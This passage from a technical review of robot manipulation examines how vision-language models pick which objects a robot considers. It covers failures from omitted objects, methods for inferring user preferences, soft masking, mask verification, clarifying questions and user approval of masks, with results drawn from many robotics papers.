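A tabletop robot also optimises much less thoroughly than the model assumes. The cup's error can't fall below zero, the task ends, and a planner like the one described earlier compares only about 9,000 action sequences per step. The theorems therefore don't imply that a robot will wreck whatever nobody selected. But they do suggest that better planning won't make up for a missing object, because a stronger planner is more likely to find and take the shortcut through the vase, which a weak one might never find.

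The model covers only omissions, because its proxy contains only attributes that the person wants more of. It doesn't cover the phone example, where the robot tries to make a change that the user doesn't consider an improvement.

One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the robot keep every attribute outside the proxy constant. With the right proxy, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. They consider this hard in general, because the set of attributes is large and unknown. It is easier on a table, where a segmentation model can outline most of the visible objects. But a strict ban on moving unselected objects would also stop the robot from shifting a kettle that is in its way.

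The other remedy is to let the person update the proxy regularly. If the robot doesn't waste resources and the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the moment, small steps are sure to help. But which attributes matter most can change as the robot works. A vase in the middle of the table may be safe to leave out of the selection until the robot nudges it to the edge.

### Misalignment or failed perception?

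Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "misalignment" for the gap between what people can specify and what they want. In this broad sense, every error in the first table of this section gives the planner or policy a misaligned goal, whatever caused it. Anyone repairing the robot needs a narrower term, because a tracker that loses the mug and a VLM that ignores wine glasses need different repairs.

In the narrower sense, "misalignment" covers only cases where the system perceived the scene correctly and carried out its plan competently, but still did something the user didn't want. If the VLM identifies the vase but classifies it as irrelevant, the error is misalignment. If SAM 3 mistakes a spatula for a spoon, the error is in perception, and if the gripper drops the right mug, the error is in control. A practical test is whether a better camera, better recognition and a steadier arm would have prevented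 the error, which they would not have done for the vase. Misalignment doesn't imply that the robot has motives of its own, since the robot in the example does exactly what its cost function rewards.

Ambiguous instructions fall in between. Suppose a user asks for "the mug", and the VLM detects three and selects the nearest, but the user meant another. The VLM has perceived the scene correctly but misinterpreted the request. This counts as misalignment in the narrower sense, though of a very ordinary kind.

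The cost function can also cause failures when no objects have been wrongly chosen. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained a small network to adjust the embeddings before comparing them, so that the cost better reflected progress toward the goal. When a wall blocked the straight path, success rose from 4 to 22 of 23 cases. The goals, world model and planner settings stayed the same, and the cost still included every patch, so the original failures came from how the cost measured progress.

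#### Substituting the user's mask

An experiment can often locate the fault. The user marks the objects by hand, and the robot repeats the task from the same starting scene with the user's mask in place of the model's. *RAIN*'s comparison with ground-truth masks works this way, with the simulator in the user's role. Three sets of runs separate the main causes:

1. The robot repeats the task with the model's own selection and masks, which shows how often the failure recurs.
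2. The robot uses the model's selection, but a person draws and tracks the outlines. If the failures mostly disappear, segmentation or tracking was at fault.
3. The robot uses the user's selection and outlines. If the failures disappear only now, the model chose the wrong objects.

If the failures persist in all three, the likely cause is the policy, the planner or the cost function. One run of each is not enough to tell, because RAIN with a VLM's masks succeeded in only about half of its attempts on new tasks, and a failed attempt could easily succeed on a second try with nothing changed. The researchers ran each task 50 times for this or a similar reason.

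Restoring the scene is easy in a simulator but hard in a kitchen, particularly after a vase has broken. If the planner uses an explicit cost, the robot doesn't have to move again, because recalculating the cost of the recorded plans with the user's mask is enough. In the constructed example, adding the vase raises plan A's cost from 0.0504 to 0.1404 and reverses the ranking.

The test compares the model's selection with what the user marked, which may not include everything the user cares about. People seldom mark a vase that they expect the robot to leave alone. If the user's mask also omits the vase, the robot would break it again in the rerun, and the model's selection would wrongly appear to be fine.

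The test can also mislead when a policy hardly uses the selected object. Shi, Ren and colleagues found that a VLA called X-VLA succeeded in 98.6% of attempts on the LIBERO Object tasks with intact images, and in 94.2% when they filled the target with the surrounding colour. It had probably learned where the targets usually are. If a policy like this goes to the wrong place, correcting the mask may change nothing, and the tester could wrongly blame its motor skills instead of its reliance on memory.

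Changing the instruction can reveal the same problem. When Shi, Ren and colleagues replaced "white mug" with "red mug" in one instruction for π0.5 or OpenVLA, the success rate rose from 75% to 100%, while replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" in another lowered it from 75% to 30%. They conclude that the wording has some influence, but the policies often keep doing the original task. Hiding the target and renaming it are therefore useful checks before substituting masks.

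### When a missing object counts as a finished task

A selection error can also make the robot stop too soon. *Bounding Boxes as Goals* (Andreyev, Eum and colleagues, 2026) describes GRASP, a system for sorting objects onto shelves. GPT-5.2 turns an instruction such as "put the blue objects on the top shelf" into labelled boxes that show where things should end up. A detector, Grounding DINO, searches every camera frame for the named objects. The system scores how well the detected boxes match the goal boxes in overlap and position, and the gripper targets the object detected with the highest confidence.

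GRASP ends the task when the score passes a threshold or when the detector finds no objects for several frames in a row. The second rule makes sense if finding no objects means that the robot has put everything away, but the detector may also have missed objects that are still in view. With nothing detected, no goal box has a match, so the score should be at its lowest, yet the system would stop just as it does after a success.

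How often this happens is unknown, because Andreyev and colleagues tested only whether the robot could find, grasp and lift an object, and left the full sorting task for later. The robot succeeded in 87% of the easy trials, 77% of the medium ones and 57% of the hard ones. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to missed or wrong detections and to hardware limits such as a narrow field of view. Early stops would therefore probably be most common in clutter. Better detection would make them rarer, but the builders also defined a finished task incorrectly in the stopping rule.

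The masked cost can also fail when the mask is empty. The formula then divides zero by zero, and a program that handles this by returning zero would give every plan a perfect score. RAIN is more cautious when the target is lost. Its network for estimating whether a subtask is complete normally uses the features inside the mask, but it uses the whole image if the mask is empty. This keeps the system running, though the estimate may be less reliable. When the network always used the whole image, success on the new tasks fell from 60.7% to 53.2%, even with ground-truth masks for the rest of the policy.

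A similar error can occur after the robot has picked up the right object. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) tested VLMs that planned manufacturing tasks from the current image alone, with no memory of earlier steps. An empty gripper looks the same whether the robot has placed a part, dropped it or never picked it up. When a part slipped out of the gripper on the way, the VLMs consistently treated it as successfully placed and moved on to the next step, which led to further failures.

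## What happens when the user cares about objects the instruction does not name?

Better detectors, trackers and memory could prevent many of the errors described so far, but they can't help when two people give a robot the same instruction in the same scene and want it to consider different objects. Suppose two users both say "put the mug on the tray" at the kitchen counter. One inherited the wine glass and wants the robot to stay well away from it, while the other bought it cheaply and would rather have the mug sooner. Even a VLM that recognised every object perfectly would return the same list for both users, because it receives the same image and words.

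The VLM needs some information about the user. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) infer this information from how a person demonstrates a task. Their method, PLGA, extends LGA, in which a language model lists the object types and colours that fit a command.

### Inferring a preference from two demonstrations

In one example, a user tells a robot to throw away a can, and a laptop lies on the floor between the robot and the bin. LGA selects the can and the bin but ignores the laptop because the user didn't say to avoid electronics, so the policy learns from images in which the laptop is masked out.

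LGA's selection depends on the scene s and the instruction ℓ. PLGA adds a hidden preference θ:

$$\hat{s} = \hat{f}(s, \ell, \theta)$$

Here ŝ is the masked scene, which keeps only the selected objects, and θ is a short phrase such as "avoid electronics". Two users with different preferences can therefore get different masks from the same scene and instruction. The robot doesn't know θ, so the system estimates it in four steps:

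1. It searches the demonstrations for pairs in which the movements differ by more than a set distance, although LGA produces the same masked scene for both. The selected objects are then in the same places, so something that LGA left out probably caused the difference.
2. GPT-4 receives a list of what the two scenes have in common and what appears in only one of them. The prompt adds that the user moved differently, but not how. GPT-4 returns several possible preferences, with confidence scores that add up to 1.
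3. The system calculates the entropy of those scores, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when no guess stands out. Below a threshold of 1.0, it accepts the most likely guess. Otherwise, it asks the user to state the preference.
4. GPT-4 goes through the object types and colours again, this time with the preference in the prompt. Its answers determine the new mask, and the policy trains on the result.

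With natural logarithms, scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, so the system would accept the first guess. Four guesses at 0.25 each have an entropy of 1.39, so it would ask.

The second step depends heavily on GPT-4's assumptions about what people usually want. If a user walks across a shirt in one demonstration and around a drill in another, they may be protecting electronics, or they may be avoiding anything hard enough to trip over. Under either explanation they would also walk around a laptop, but they would walk around a brick only if they were worried about tripping.

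### How well PLGA has worked

Peng and colleagues first tested nine scenarios with a simulated arm that picked up, placed or swept objects. Each scenario had an unstated preference, such as picking only ripe tomatoes or sweeping food around a hot stove. The policies learned from 20 demonstrations per scenario, ten with the relevant feature present and ten without. Training included only some of the objects that each preference covered.

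PLGA tended to succeed more often than LGA and a policy trained on unmasked images, but the gain was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios. Peng and colleagues used five test scenes, so the results in the other five scenarios are inconclusive and don't count against the method. A bigger problem is that they chose preferences most people share, so GPT-4 could guess that a user wants to avoid a hot stove without learning anything about that user.

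A study with 12 participants used preferences that were more personal: a favourite food, a preferred dish and a type of object to avoid. GPT-4's guesses had higher entropy than in the first experiment (p = 0.005), as they should if high entropy is to trigger a question to the user. But the researchers chose the entropy threshold of 1.0 after seeing these values, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

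Participants stated their preferences in a sentence and, in a separate condition, corrected LGA's list of relevant features by hand. They reported much less effort and frustration with the sentence (p < 0.001 for both), which Peng and colleagues admit is unsurprising. Policies trained with the stated preferences also did better than those trained with LGA's uncorrected list. The participants' own corrected lists defined the right answers, which is a fairer standard than lists written by researchers. But participants described their preferences instead of demonstrating them, so the study doesn't test whether ordinary people's demonstrations would reveal that a preference exists.

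The last test used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In the demonstrations, an operator steered it across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. It then avoided a laptop, which it had never seen in training, and walked across a pair of trousers. In another task, it learned to put a soda can in the recycling bin if there was one and otherwise in the trash. The researchers tested it on this task with a water bottle. They report that it completed both tasks consistently but give no counts.

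PLGA can learn only those preferences that change how someone moves. If the wine glass stood out of the arm's way in every demonstration, the user would move the same way with or without it, and no pair of demonstrations would show that they cared about it. People also vary their movements for no particular reason, which could lead GPT-4 to invent a preference. The experiments don't show how often this would happen, because the simulated demonstrations came from a program. GPT-4 also can't infer how much space to leave around a laptop, because it learns only that the movements differed.

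The preference must also be expressible in words, because either GPT-4 or the user has to name it, and the recognition software needs a word for each object involved. As in the real-robot tests of LGA, poor descriptions of objects caused most of Spot's failures.

### Do newer models infer preferences better?

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea, and its latest results include models from 2026. Each of its 5,000 simulated cases pairs three demonstrations with a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene. The model must name the preference that applies. GPT-5.5 received a written record of the scenes and actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received video frames.

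| Preference | Model | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where items go or how to handle them | GPT-5.5 | 92.5% | 82.0% |
| Where items go or how to handle them | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.3% | 31.9% |
| What order to do things in | GPT-5.5 | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| What order to do things in | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most placement preferences from common sense alone, so demonstrations added only about 10 points. They helped far more with the order of tasks, which is hard to guess from common sense. Gemini's lower scores suggest that extracting a preference from video is still hard, though differences between the models may explain some of the gap.

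Xu and colleagues also counted how many actions they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn each plan into the correct one. For placement preferences, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 changes on average when it planned straight from the demonstrations, and 2.4 when it first put the preference into words. When the researchers told it the preference, the average fell to 0.1, so the main difficulty was working out what the user wanted. The improvement when GPT-5.5 put the preference into words first also supports PLGA's design.

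A VLA may fail even when it receives the preference in words. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) adds user profiles to simulated tasks. For example, a user who "prefers to protect table surfaces" wants the mug on a coaster. The VLA π0.5 completed 97.6% of tasks without a preference, but only 19.1% when a profile changed the correct object or destination. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that followed the profiles raised the 19.1% to 86.7%, but the fine-tuned model completed only 34.0% of such tasks in unfamiliar layouts. This is a reason to have a separate VLM turn the preference into an explicit selection before the policy acts.

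A user can also state a preference while the robot is working. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which starts from a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model adds the laptop to the features that the robot takes into account, widens it to cover all electronics, and removes features that no longer seem relevant. Demonstrations then determine how much weight each feature gets. (*Masked IRL* (2025) also combines demonstrations with a language model's judgement of what is relevant.)

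FLEX argues that language is better than demonstrations for identifying which features matter, because one demonstration can fit many explanations. But the model still has to guess how far to generalise. Someone who wants coffee kept away from an expensive laptop may not mind it near an old calculator, and a robot that avoids both will take unnecessary detours. The removal step is riskier, since a correction about the laptop could lead the model to exclude the wine glass from the objects that matter.

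### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Sometimes the user cares about one object that looks much like its neighbours. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) let the user register such an object with about five photographs. When the user says "bring my cup", a detector finds every cup in view. The system matches each photograph to the cup it most resembles and picks the cup with the most matches. It then tints that cup in the camera image, for example red, and changes the instruction to "bring the red cup". A tracker keeps the tint on the same cup as the robot moves.

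The VLA needs no retraining, and Lee and colleagues found that it handled the correct object more often than policies without this help, both in simulation and on a real arm. Without either the tint or the new wording, it chose among similar objects almost at random. But the vote produces a winner whenever the detector finds at least one cup, so if the user's cup is in the dishwasher, the robot will probably bring somebody else's.

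Photographs identify an object, but the user still has to say how the robot should treat it. The same five pictures of a wine glass could mean "bring me this" or "never touch this".

### What a well-kept room reveals

The state of a room can also give a robot evidence of what the user cares about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a fragile vase is still whole in a room that someone often walks through, that person has probably taken care not to break it. The robot can infer this without having watched the person or been told about the vase.

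Suppose a careless person has a 20% chance of breaking the vase each time they pass it, and a careful person has a 1% chance. After ten passes, the vase survives with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 if the person is careless and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 if they are careful. A robot that began with even odds and sees the vase intact should now be about 89% confident that the person is careful. If nobody had walked past the vase, it would have survived either way, and the odds would stay even.

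Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for whole sequences of actions. It describes a person's preferences by weights w on features such as the number of broken vases. It then finds the weights that make the present state s₀ most likely, adding up every past that could have led to it:

$$p(s_0 \mid w) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid w)$$

The robot adds these inferred weights to those for its stated task. In small simulated worlds, the algorithm behaved as intended in five of six cases. The robot avoided a vase that the instruction didn't mention, and it used up a battery to keep a toy train running, because the scene suggested the owner had done the same.

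A simpler rule that penalised every change to the scene also protected the vase, but it made the robot break the toy train immediately to keep it in place. The inferred preferences avoided this mistake because the train's position did not affect how well they explained the scene.

The algorithm failed when the vase was far from the person's usual route. It was given the person's starting point, and no sensible path from there went near the vase, so the intact vase was not evidence that the person cared about it. The robot's path crossed that spot, and the robot broke the vase. When the researchers withheld the starting point, the algorithm's inference also included routes that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

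The inference also depends on actions leaving visible traces. In Shah and colleagues' room, walking on a carpet changes nothing, so the carpet's condition reveals little about whether people mind it being walked on. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a contrasting example, a pristine carpet beside a paved path. Footprints would show on this carpet, so their absence suggests that people have deliberately kept off.

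This method would be much harder to use in a real kitchen. Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm exact rules for how the world changes and a list of features, so someone had already decided that broken vases might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state, but reproducing a skill is a different problem from deciding which objects to protect. The inferred preferences also tend to favour leaving things as they are, which conflicts with almost any task. The state of a shared kitchen reflects everyone who uses it, so an intact glass doesn't show which user cares about it.

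Still, the basic argument helps with the phone that a user moved after taking the goal photo. The phone's current position is more recent evidence of what the user wants than the photo is, so the robot has good reason to leave it there.

### When do a robot and a user share a representation?

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, define what all these methods are trying to achieve. They assume that a person reduces a scene to a representation φ_H, which contains only what matters to them for the task. The robot has its own representation φ_R, based on its own sensors. The two are well aligned when this score is high:

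$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(\mathbf{o}_R) - \phi_H(\mathbf{o}_H)\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

Here **o**_R and **o**_H are the robot's and the person's observations of the same situation **s**. The first term measures how accurately a simple linear transformation F can recover the person's representation from the robot's. The second penalises the robot for the number of dimensions it uses, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

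Suppose a user cares about the mug, the tray and the wine glass. A robot that represents only the mug and the tray cannot recover the glass's position, so it does badly on the first term. One that represents all twenty objects on the counter can recover everything but is penalized for the extra seventeen. The robot should therefore represent what the user cares about and little else. Bobu and colleagues also want the representation to be easy for people to teach and understand, and a mask drawn over the camera image does fairly well on both.

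They don't offer a practical way to maximise the score, since nobody can observe φ_H directly. *What Matters to You?* (2023) uses comparisons instead, defining a representation by which of two recordings the representation places closer to a third. A person can make these comparisons without explaining them in words.

Two users may both care about the wine glass, one wanting it left alone and the other wanting it washed. The robot would need the same objects in its representation for both users but a different goal for each.

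For a robot with several users, Bobu and colleagues suggest representing everything that any of them cares about, aligning with each person separately, or starting with the combined representation and then adapting it to each person. The combined representation works reasonably well for objects to leave alone. The robot would protect the inherited glass no matter who asked for the mug, and a user who doesn't care about the glass would wait slightly longer. But if one user wants the glass washed and another wants it left alone, the robot has to know whose instruction it is following, or ask.

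Current policies don't reliably resolve conflicts between a task and a user's preference, even when the prompt includes both. When Li and colleagues gave a fine-tuned π0.5 a preference incompatible with its task, it completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%.

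## How can a wrong choice be noticed and corrected?

A robot can deal with a wrong selection by asking the user, trying again after a failure, relying less on the selection, checking each mask before acting on it, or showing its masks to the user for approval. The table compares these five remedies on the six errors from the mug-and-tray example. The entries are inferences from how each remedy works, since no experiment appears to have tested all five on the same errors.

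| Error | Retry after failure | Soft masking | Mask check | Question to the user | Masks shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instance | No | No | Yes | If the robot notices several matches | Yes |
| Omitted obstacle | Often | Partly | No | No | If the user thinks of it |
| Omitted object that should stay put | Seldom | Partly | No | Seldom | If the user thinks of it |
| Irrelevant object included | Seldom | Partly | No | No | Yes |
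| Wrong grouping | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Drifting mask | Sometimes | Partly | At the next check | No | While the user watches |

### Trying again after a failure

*VLM-Focus*, by Liao, Holladay and colleagues, describes a system that revises its selection of objects when something goes wrong. As in their *LENS*, GPT-4o drops irrelevant objects (*pruning*) and combines objects that the robot can treat as one, such as a stack or a pile (*merging*). The simplified scene then goes to a task planner, a controller that plans pushes, or a VLA.

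A time-out or an error code from the planner or the controller triggers a new query to GPT-4o. The planner has 120 seconds to find a plan, and the controller has 250 control cycles. The new query includes GPT-4o's previous answer and a short message. After a planner failure, the message is a request for a larger set of objects "that is not just goal objects", and after a controller failure it is only a statement that the previous answer was not solvable. Neither message includes the cause of the failure. The planner's message could lead GPT-4o to add a kettle it had left out, but it gives no reason to switch to a different mug.

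In simulated planning tests, the robot had to move blocks surrounded by clutter. Pruning and merging made little difference in light clutter but raised success in heavy clutter. When clutter blocked the target, the planner with a VLM and a shortened prompt succeeded in 52% of trials, compared with 20% for the planner without a VLM. Both planners got a second run, so the extra attempt alone doesn't explain the difference.

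The controller had to push a G-shaped block to a target position. In simulation, it succeeded in all 18 trials with VLM-Focus and in 13 without it. Keeping the objects nearest to the goal worked less well than asking GPT-4o which ones to keep, because an object further away can also block the path.

On a real robot arm, the controller succeeded within three attempts in 77% of trials with pruning and 87% with merging. The figures aren't comparable, because the pruning trials required the right position and orientation, while the merging trials required only a rough position. With pruning, some trials succeeded only on the second or third attempt. Liao and colleagues did not test retrying with the same selection, so some of these recoveries may have come from the extra attempt rather than from a changed selection.

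The paper's conclusion that the results don't depend on the exact prompt holds for pruning, which still succeeded in 77% of the controller's trials with the shortened prompt, but the paper lists merging at 0%.

The VLA tests did not use retries. On simulated tasks with bowls, π0.5 succeeded in 85% of attempts without clutter and 50% after the researchers added more bowls. Success rose to 70% when GPT-4o chose, once at the start, which objects to keep in the image, using object outlines supplied by the simulator. On a real arm without those outlines, this filtering raised success at picking up toy fruit from 2 to 18 of 40 attempts.

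In one simulated scene, the instruction was ambiguous and GPT-4o kept a second possible destination in the image along with the correct one. If the robot had put the bowl at the wrong destination, nothing would have triggered a new query.

For the real arm, GPT-4o had to list every distractor, including any object it was unsure about, unless the task mentioned that object. On the kitchen counter, this rule would probably remove both the kettle and the wine glass from the VLA's view, but the task planner would still check for collisions with them.

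The software retries only when it detects a failure. Liao and colleagues' trigger would therefore miss errors like the one in the vase example, where the robot finishes its task but harms something the user values, although they did not test this. Putting the wrong mug on the tray wouldn't trigger a retry either.

Even when a retry occurs, it may come too late. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning could lead to failures the robot can't recover from. They suggest testing the simplified scene in simulation first, but say this takes too much computation for some controllers.

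### Relying less on the selection

Soft masking can limit the damage from a wrong selection, though it doesn't detect the error. *Masked IRL* uses soft masking in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a reward function from a person's demonstrations. A reward function scores the robot's movements, and many can fit the same demonstration. If guiding the arm around a laptop also brings it closer to someone at the table, the robot can't determine which of the two the person wanted.

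An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" helps the system work out which details of a movement matter. The system describes each moment of the movement with 19 numbers, which give the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form a mask over the list of numbers instead of over an image.

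Hard masking would set the irrelevant numbers to zero. If GPT-4o wrongly marked the laptop's position as irrelevant, the reward function would never receive it, and no number of demonstrations could teach the robot to avoid the laptop. *Masked IRL* keeps all 19 numbers and adds a penalty during training:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|$$

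Here r(s | ℓ) is the reward for state s under instruction ℓ, and m_j is the mask's value for number j. The state s^(j) is a copy of s with random noise added to number j. The sum covers the states in a demonstration, and 𝔼 averages over the demonstrations. If a number is relevant, 1 − m_j is zero and there is no penalty. If it is irrelevant, the penalty grows with the effect that changing it has on the reward. The full training objective is

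$$J = L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}$$

L_IRL is low when the reward function makes the person's demonstrations likely compared with other movements, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose GPT-4o has wrongly marked the laptop as irrelevant, and adding noise to one of its coordinates changes the reward from 2.0 to 1.7. This adds 0.3 to the penalty. But if the person keeps steering around the laptop, a reward function that ignores it fits the demonstrations poorly, which raises L_IRL. With enough such demonstrations and a moderate λ, the trained reward function will use the laptop's position despite the penalty.

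The researchers compared the two kinds of masking in a simulation where a robot arm delivers a coffee mug. They defined 242 possible preferences about five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. They measured how often the learned reward function identified the better of two movements.

With correct masks, both methods did better than a version given the instruction but no mask. Hard masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations than soft masking to reach similar performance. With GPT-4o's masks, hard masking did poorly, especially at high numbers of demonstrations, while soft masking still beat the version without a mask. This fits the argument for soft masking, since extra demonstrations can't help a reward function that never receives the necessary information.

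The researchers also tested the reward functions on demonstrations that two experts gave by guiding a real robot arm. They measured how far each reward function's chosen movement fell short of the best one available. Compared with using no mask, soft masking reduced this shortfall by 45% with GPT-4o's masks and by 59% with correct masks.

GPT-4o's mistakes depended on how clear the instruction was. The table covers six simple preferences, each about one object.

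| Instruction | Share of relevant numbers that GPT-4o included | Share of included numbers that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 100% | 79% |
| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 91% | 53% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 88% | 71% |

To clarify an instruction, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and inferred what the person was avoiding. It found the intended meaning 76% of the time. Clarifying instructions this way removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks but did not reduce omissions.

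Qi and Yang's obstacle experiment, described earlier, also favours soft masking. But soft masking can only recover information the system already has. In *Masked IRL*, the researchers chose which objects the 19 numbers describe, so a wine glass would be missing whatever GPT-4o selected. As with PLGA, the person's movements in the demonstrations must also reflect what they care about.

### Checking a mask before the robot moves

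Some systems check the selection in advance. The CGVD filter compares SAM 3's confidence in competing labels, and *RAIN* lets its VLM report that a target is absent. *MaskHarness-WAM* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeats such a check at the start of every subtask. Its robot must move identical blocks or test tubes in a prescribed order, so it can identify each one only by its position, such as "third from the left".

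A planner divides the instruction into subtasks, and SAM 3 draws a mask for the current target. The system overlays this mask on the full picture from the robot's head camera, and the VLM Qwen3.5 checks whether the highlighted object is the right one. If Qwen3.5 rejects the mask, the system takes a new picture, draws a new mask and checks again. The policy that moves the arms receives only accepted masks.

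After the robot moves, Qwen3.5 compares the scene with a picture from the start of the subtask. The robot goes on to the next object only if Qwen3.5 confirms that the current subtask is complete. The system also draws a new mask each time, so it doesn't have to track one mask through the whole task.

Huang and colleagues ran 25 trials in each of six settings with three, four or five objects, and the robot completed the whole sequence in 84 to 96% of trials, depending on the setting. They compared it with MaskWAM, a policy that also uses masks but has no such checks. MaskWAM succeeded in 56% of trials with three blocks and at most 8% in the other five settings. The full system succeeded in 68% of trials with pieces of bread, which were not in its training data.

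The mask check may account for only part of this improvement. The full system also plans the subtasks, records which objects it has moved and checks whether each subtask is complete. Huang and colleagues did not test the system without the mask check, and they don't report how many masks Qwen3.5 rejected or whether those rejections were correct.

The check also compares the mask only with the planner's description of the target, so if the planner wrote "leftmost" when the user meant the rightmost block, a mask on the leftmost block would pass. Because Qwen3.5 judges one highlighted object at a time, the check would not detect a missing kettle.

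A builder could ask the VLM a broader question, such as whether the selection leaves out anything important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this would work. It found that language models reviewing AI-written clinical notes were poor at detecting omissions. Five kinds of remedy, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes, did not make detection good enough to use. Those models reviewed text, so a VLM looking at a kitchen might do better.

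### Asking the user

A robot can ask for details that an instruction leaves out, but only if it notices that something is missing. Rana, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning*, describe SG-CoT, a planner that looks for such gaps before it acts. It considers the set of objects in the scene that match the instruction:

$$X_{\text{match}}=\{\,o\in X_{\text{scene}} : A(o)\supseteq A(I)\,\}$$

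A(I) is the set of attributes that instruction I gives for an object, and A(o) is the set of attributes that object o has. An object matches if it has every attribute in the instruction. Three kinds of problem call for a question:

- The object is absent, so nothing matches.
- Several objects match, as when the user asks for "the mug" and there are three.
- The instruction is underspecified, as in "place something over the green bowl".

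A VLM first turns the camera image into a *scene graph*, a list of objects with their attributes and the relations between them. A language model then looks up the parts it needs. In one example, the user asks for the block inside the red bowl. The model finds two red bowls, looks up what is inside each, and asks whether the user means the yellow block or the blue one. Success fell from 78% to 39% when the model received the whole graph at once instead of looking things up step by step.

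Rana and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials for each kind of problem. The table compares SG-CoT with Inner Monologue, an earlier planner. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Problem | SG-CoT asked a question | SG-CoT completed the task | Inner Monologue asked a question | Inner Monologue completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object absent | 96% | 86% | 81% | 48% |
| Several objects match | 77% | 51% | 70% | 62% |
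| Instruction underspecified | 99% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

SG-CoT performed worst when several objects matched the request. Rana and colleagues explain that a robot can pick one of two red blocks and continue, but it can't pick up a block that isn't there. So with three mugs on the counter, a robot like this might choose one without asking in about a quarter of cases.

SG-CoT also completed fewer of these tasks than Inner Monologue, although it asked more often. The scoring may partly explain this, because a program simulated the user and supplied the missing object only if the model had correctly labelled the type of problem. A person could have answered a sensible question even if the label was wrong.

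The tests don't show how people would react to the questions. Rana and colleagues also ran 100 trials with clear instructions but don't report those results separately, so it is unclear how often the robot would ask unnecessary questions.

SG-CoT asks about the objects in the instruction, so nothing would prompt it to ask about the wine glass. Errors in the scene graph can also hide an ambiguity. If the VLM overlooks two of the three mugs, only one object matches and the robot doesn't ask. PLGA's entropy test can lead to a question about an unstated preference, but only after a person's demonstrations have suggested that one exists.

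A robot could also ask about objects nobody has mentioned. In *EgoAsk* (2026), participants wearing smart glasses tidied everyday objects while a robot asked about things it didn't know, such as what a red cup was for or who owned a notebook. When participants had to decide what to teach the robot, they found it hard to know what it needed and worried about leaving something out. The robot's questions revealed some of these gaps, but participants could still worry that they had missed something.

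Participants who valued a particular question did not necessarily want to be asked about every object. Questions during the task could interrupt it, but questions afterwards relied on memory, and one participant found it hard to recall small objects put down without thinking. A robot about to reach past a wine glass would have to ask beforehand, and it would need some way to decide which objects to ask about, such as the glass rather than the tea towel.

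### Showing the selection for approval

The robot can also display its masks on a screen and wait for the user to approve them. The user can then spot and correct some errors, such as a coloured area that covers the wrong mug, includes the saucer or marks a tea towel.

Clicking on the intended object can be an effective correction. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA to accept spoken-style instructions, clicks or both. In real-robot trials with unfamiliar kinds of objects, the VLA succeeded every time when the user clicked on the object, but only 16.7% of the time when the user described it in words.

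An omitted object, by contrast, is left uncoloured. To notice that the wine glass is missing from the selection, the user has to examine the uncoloured parts of the picture and think about what should be marked. This is a reason to expect people to overlook omissions more often than wrong inclusions.

A plain mask also doesn't show what the robot will do with an object. If the wine glass is coloured in, the robot may be planning to avoid it or to pick it up. *DeicticVLA* keeps separate masks for the object to move, the destination and any reference object, but two of the four designs in its main comparison combine them into one mask before the policy receives them. A screen showing only the combined mask would not show which object has which role, or whether the robot plans to leave a phone where it is or return it to its place in the goal photo.

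No user study appears to have tested whether people notice omissions in masks chosen by a VLM. Yanagida and colleagues suggest having a VLM propose regions for the user to confirm or revise, but they leave this to future work and say it still needs a user study. In *Intuitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), 20 participants saw segmentation masks on a screen, but they chose the objects themselves by pointing. Participants in the LGA study corrected GPT-4's choices, but they did so in a written list of object types and colours.

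#### Finding an object that the robot missed

In the closest robot study, *Happily Error After* (2023), Wozniak, Stower and colleagues put a hammer, a screwdriver and a banana in front of a robot arm and made the system fail to detect one of them. The 56 participants saw virtual copies of the two detected objects alongside a live camera feed. They had to work out which object was missing, add it, and have the robot pick it up. Each participant did this four times in virtual reality and four times on an ordinary screen.

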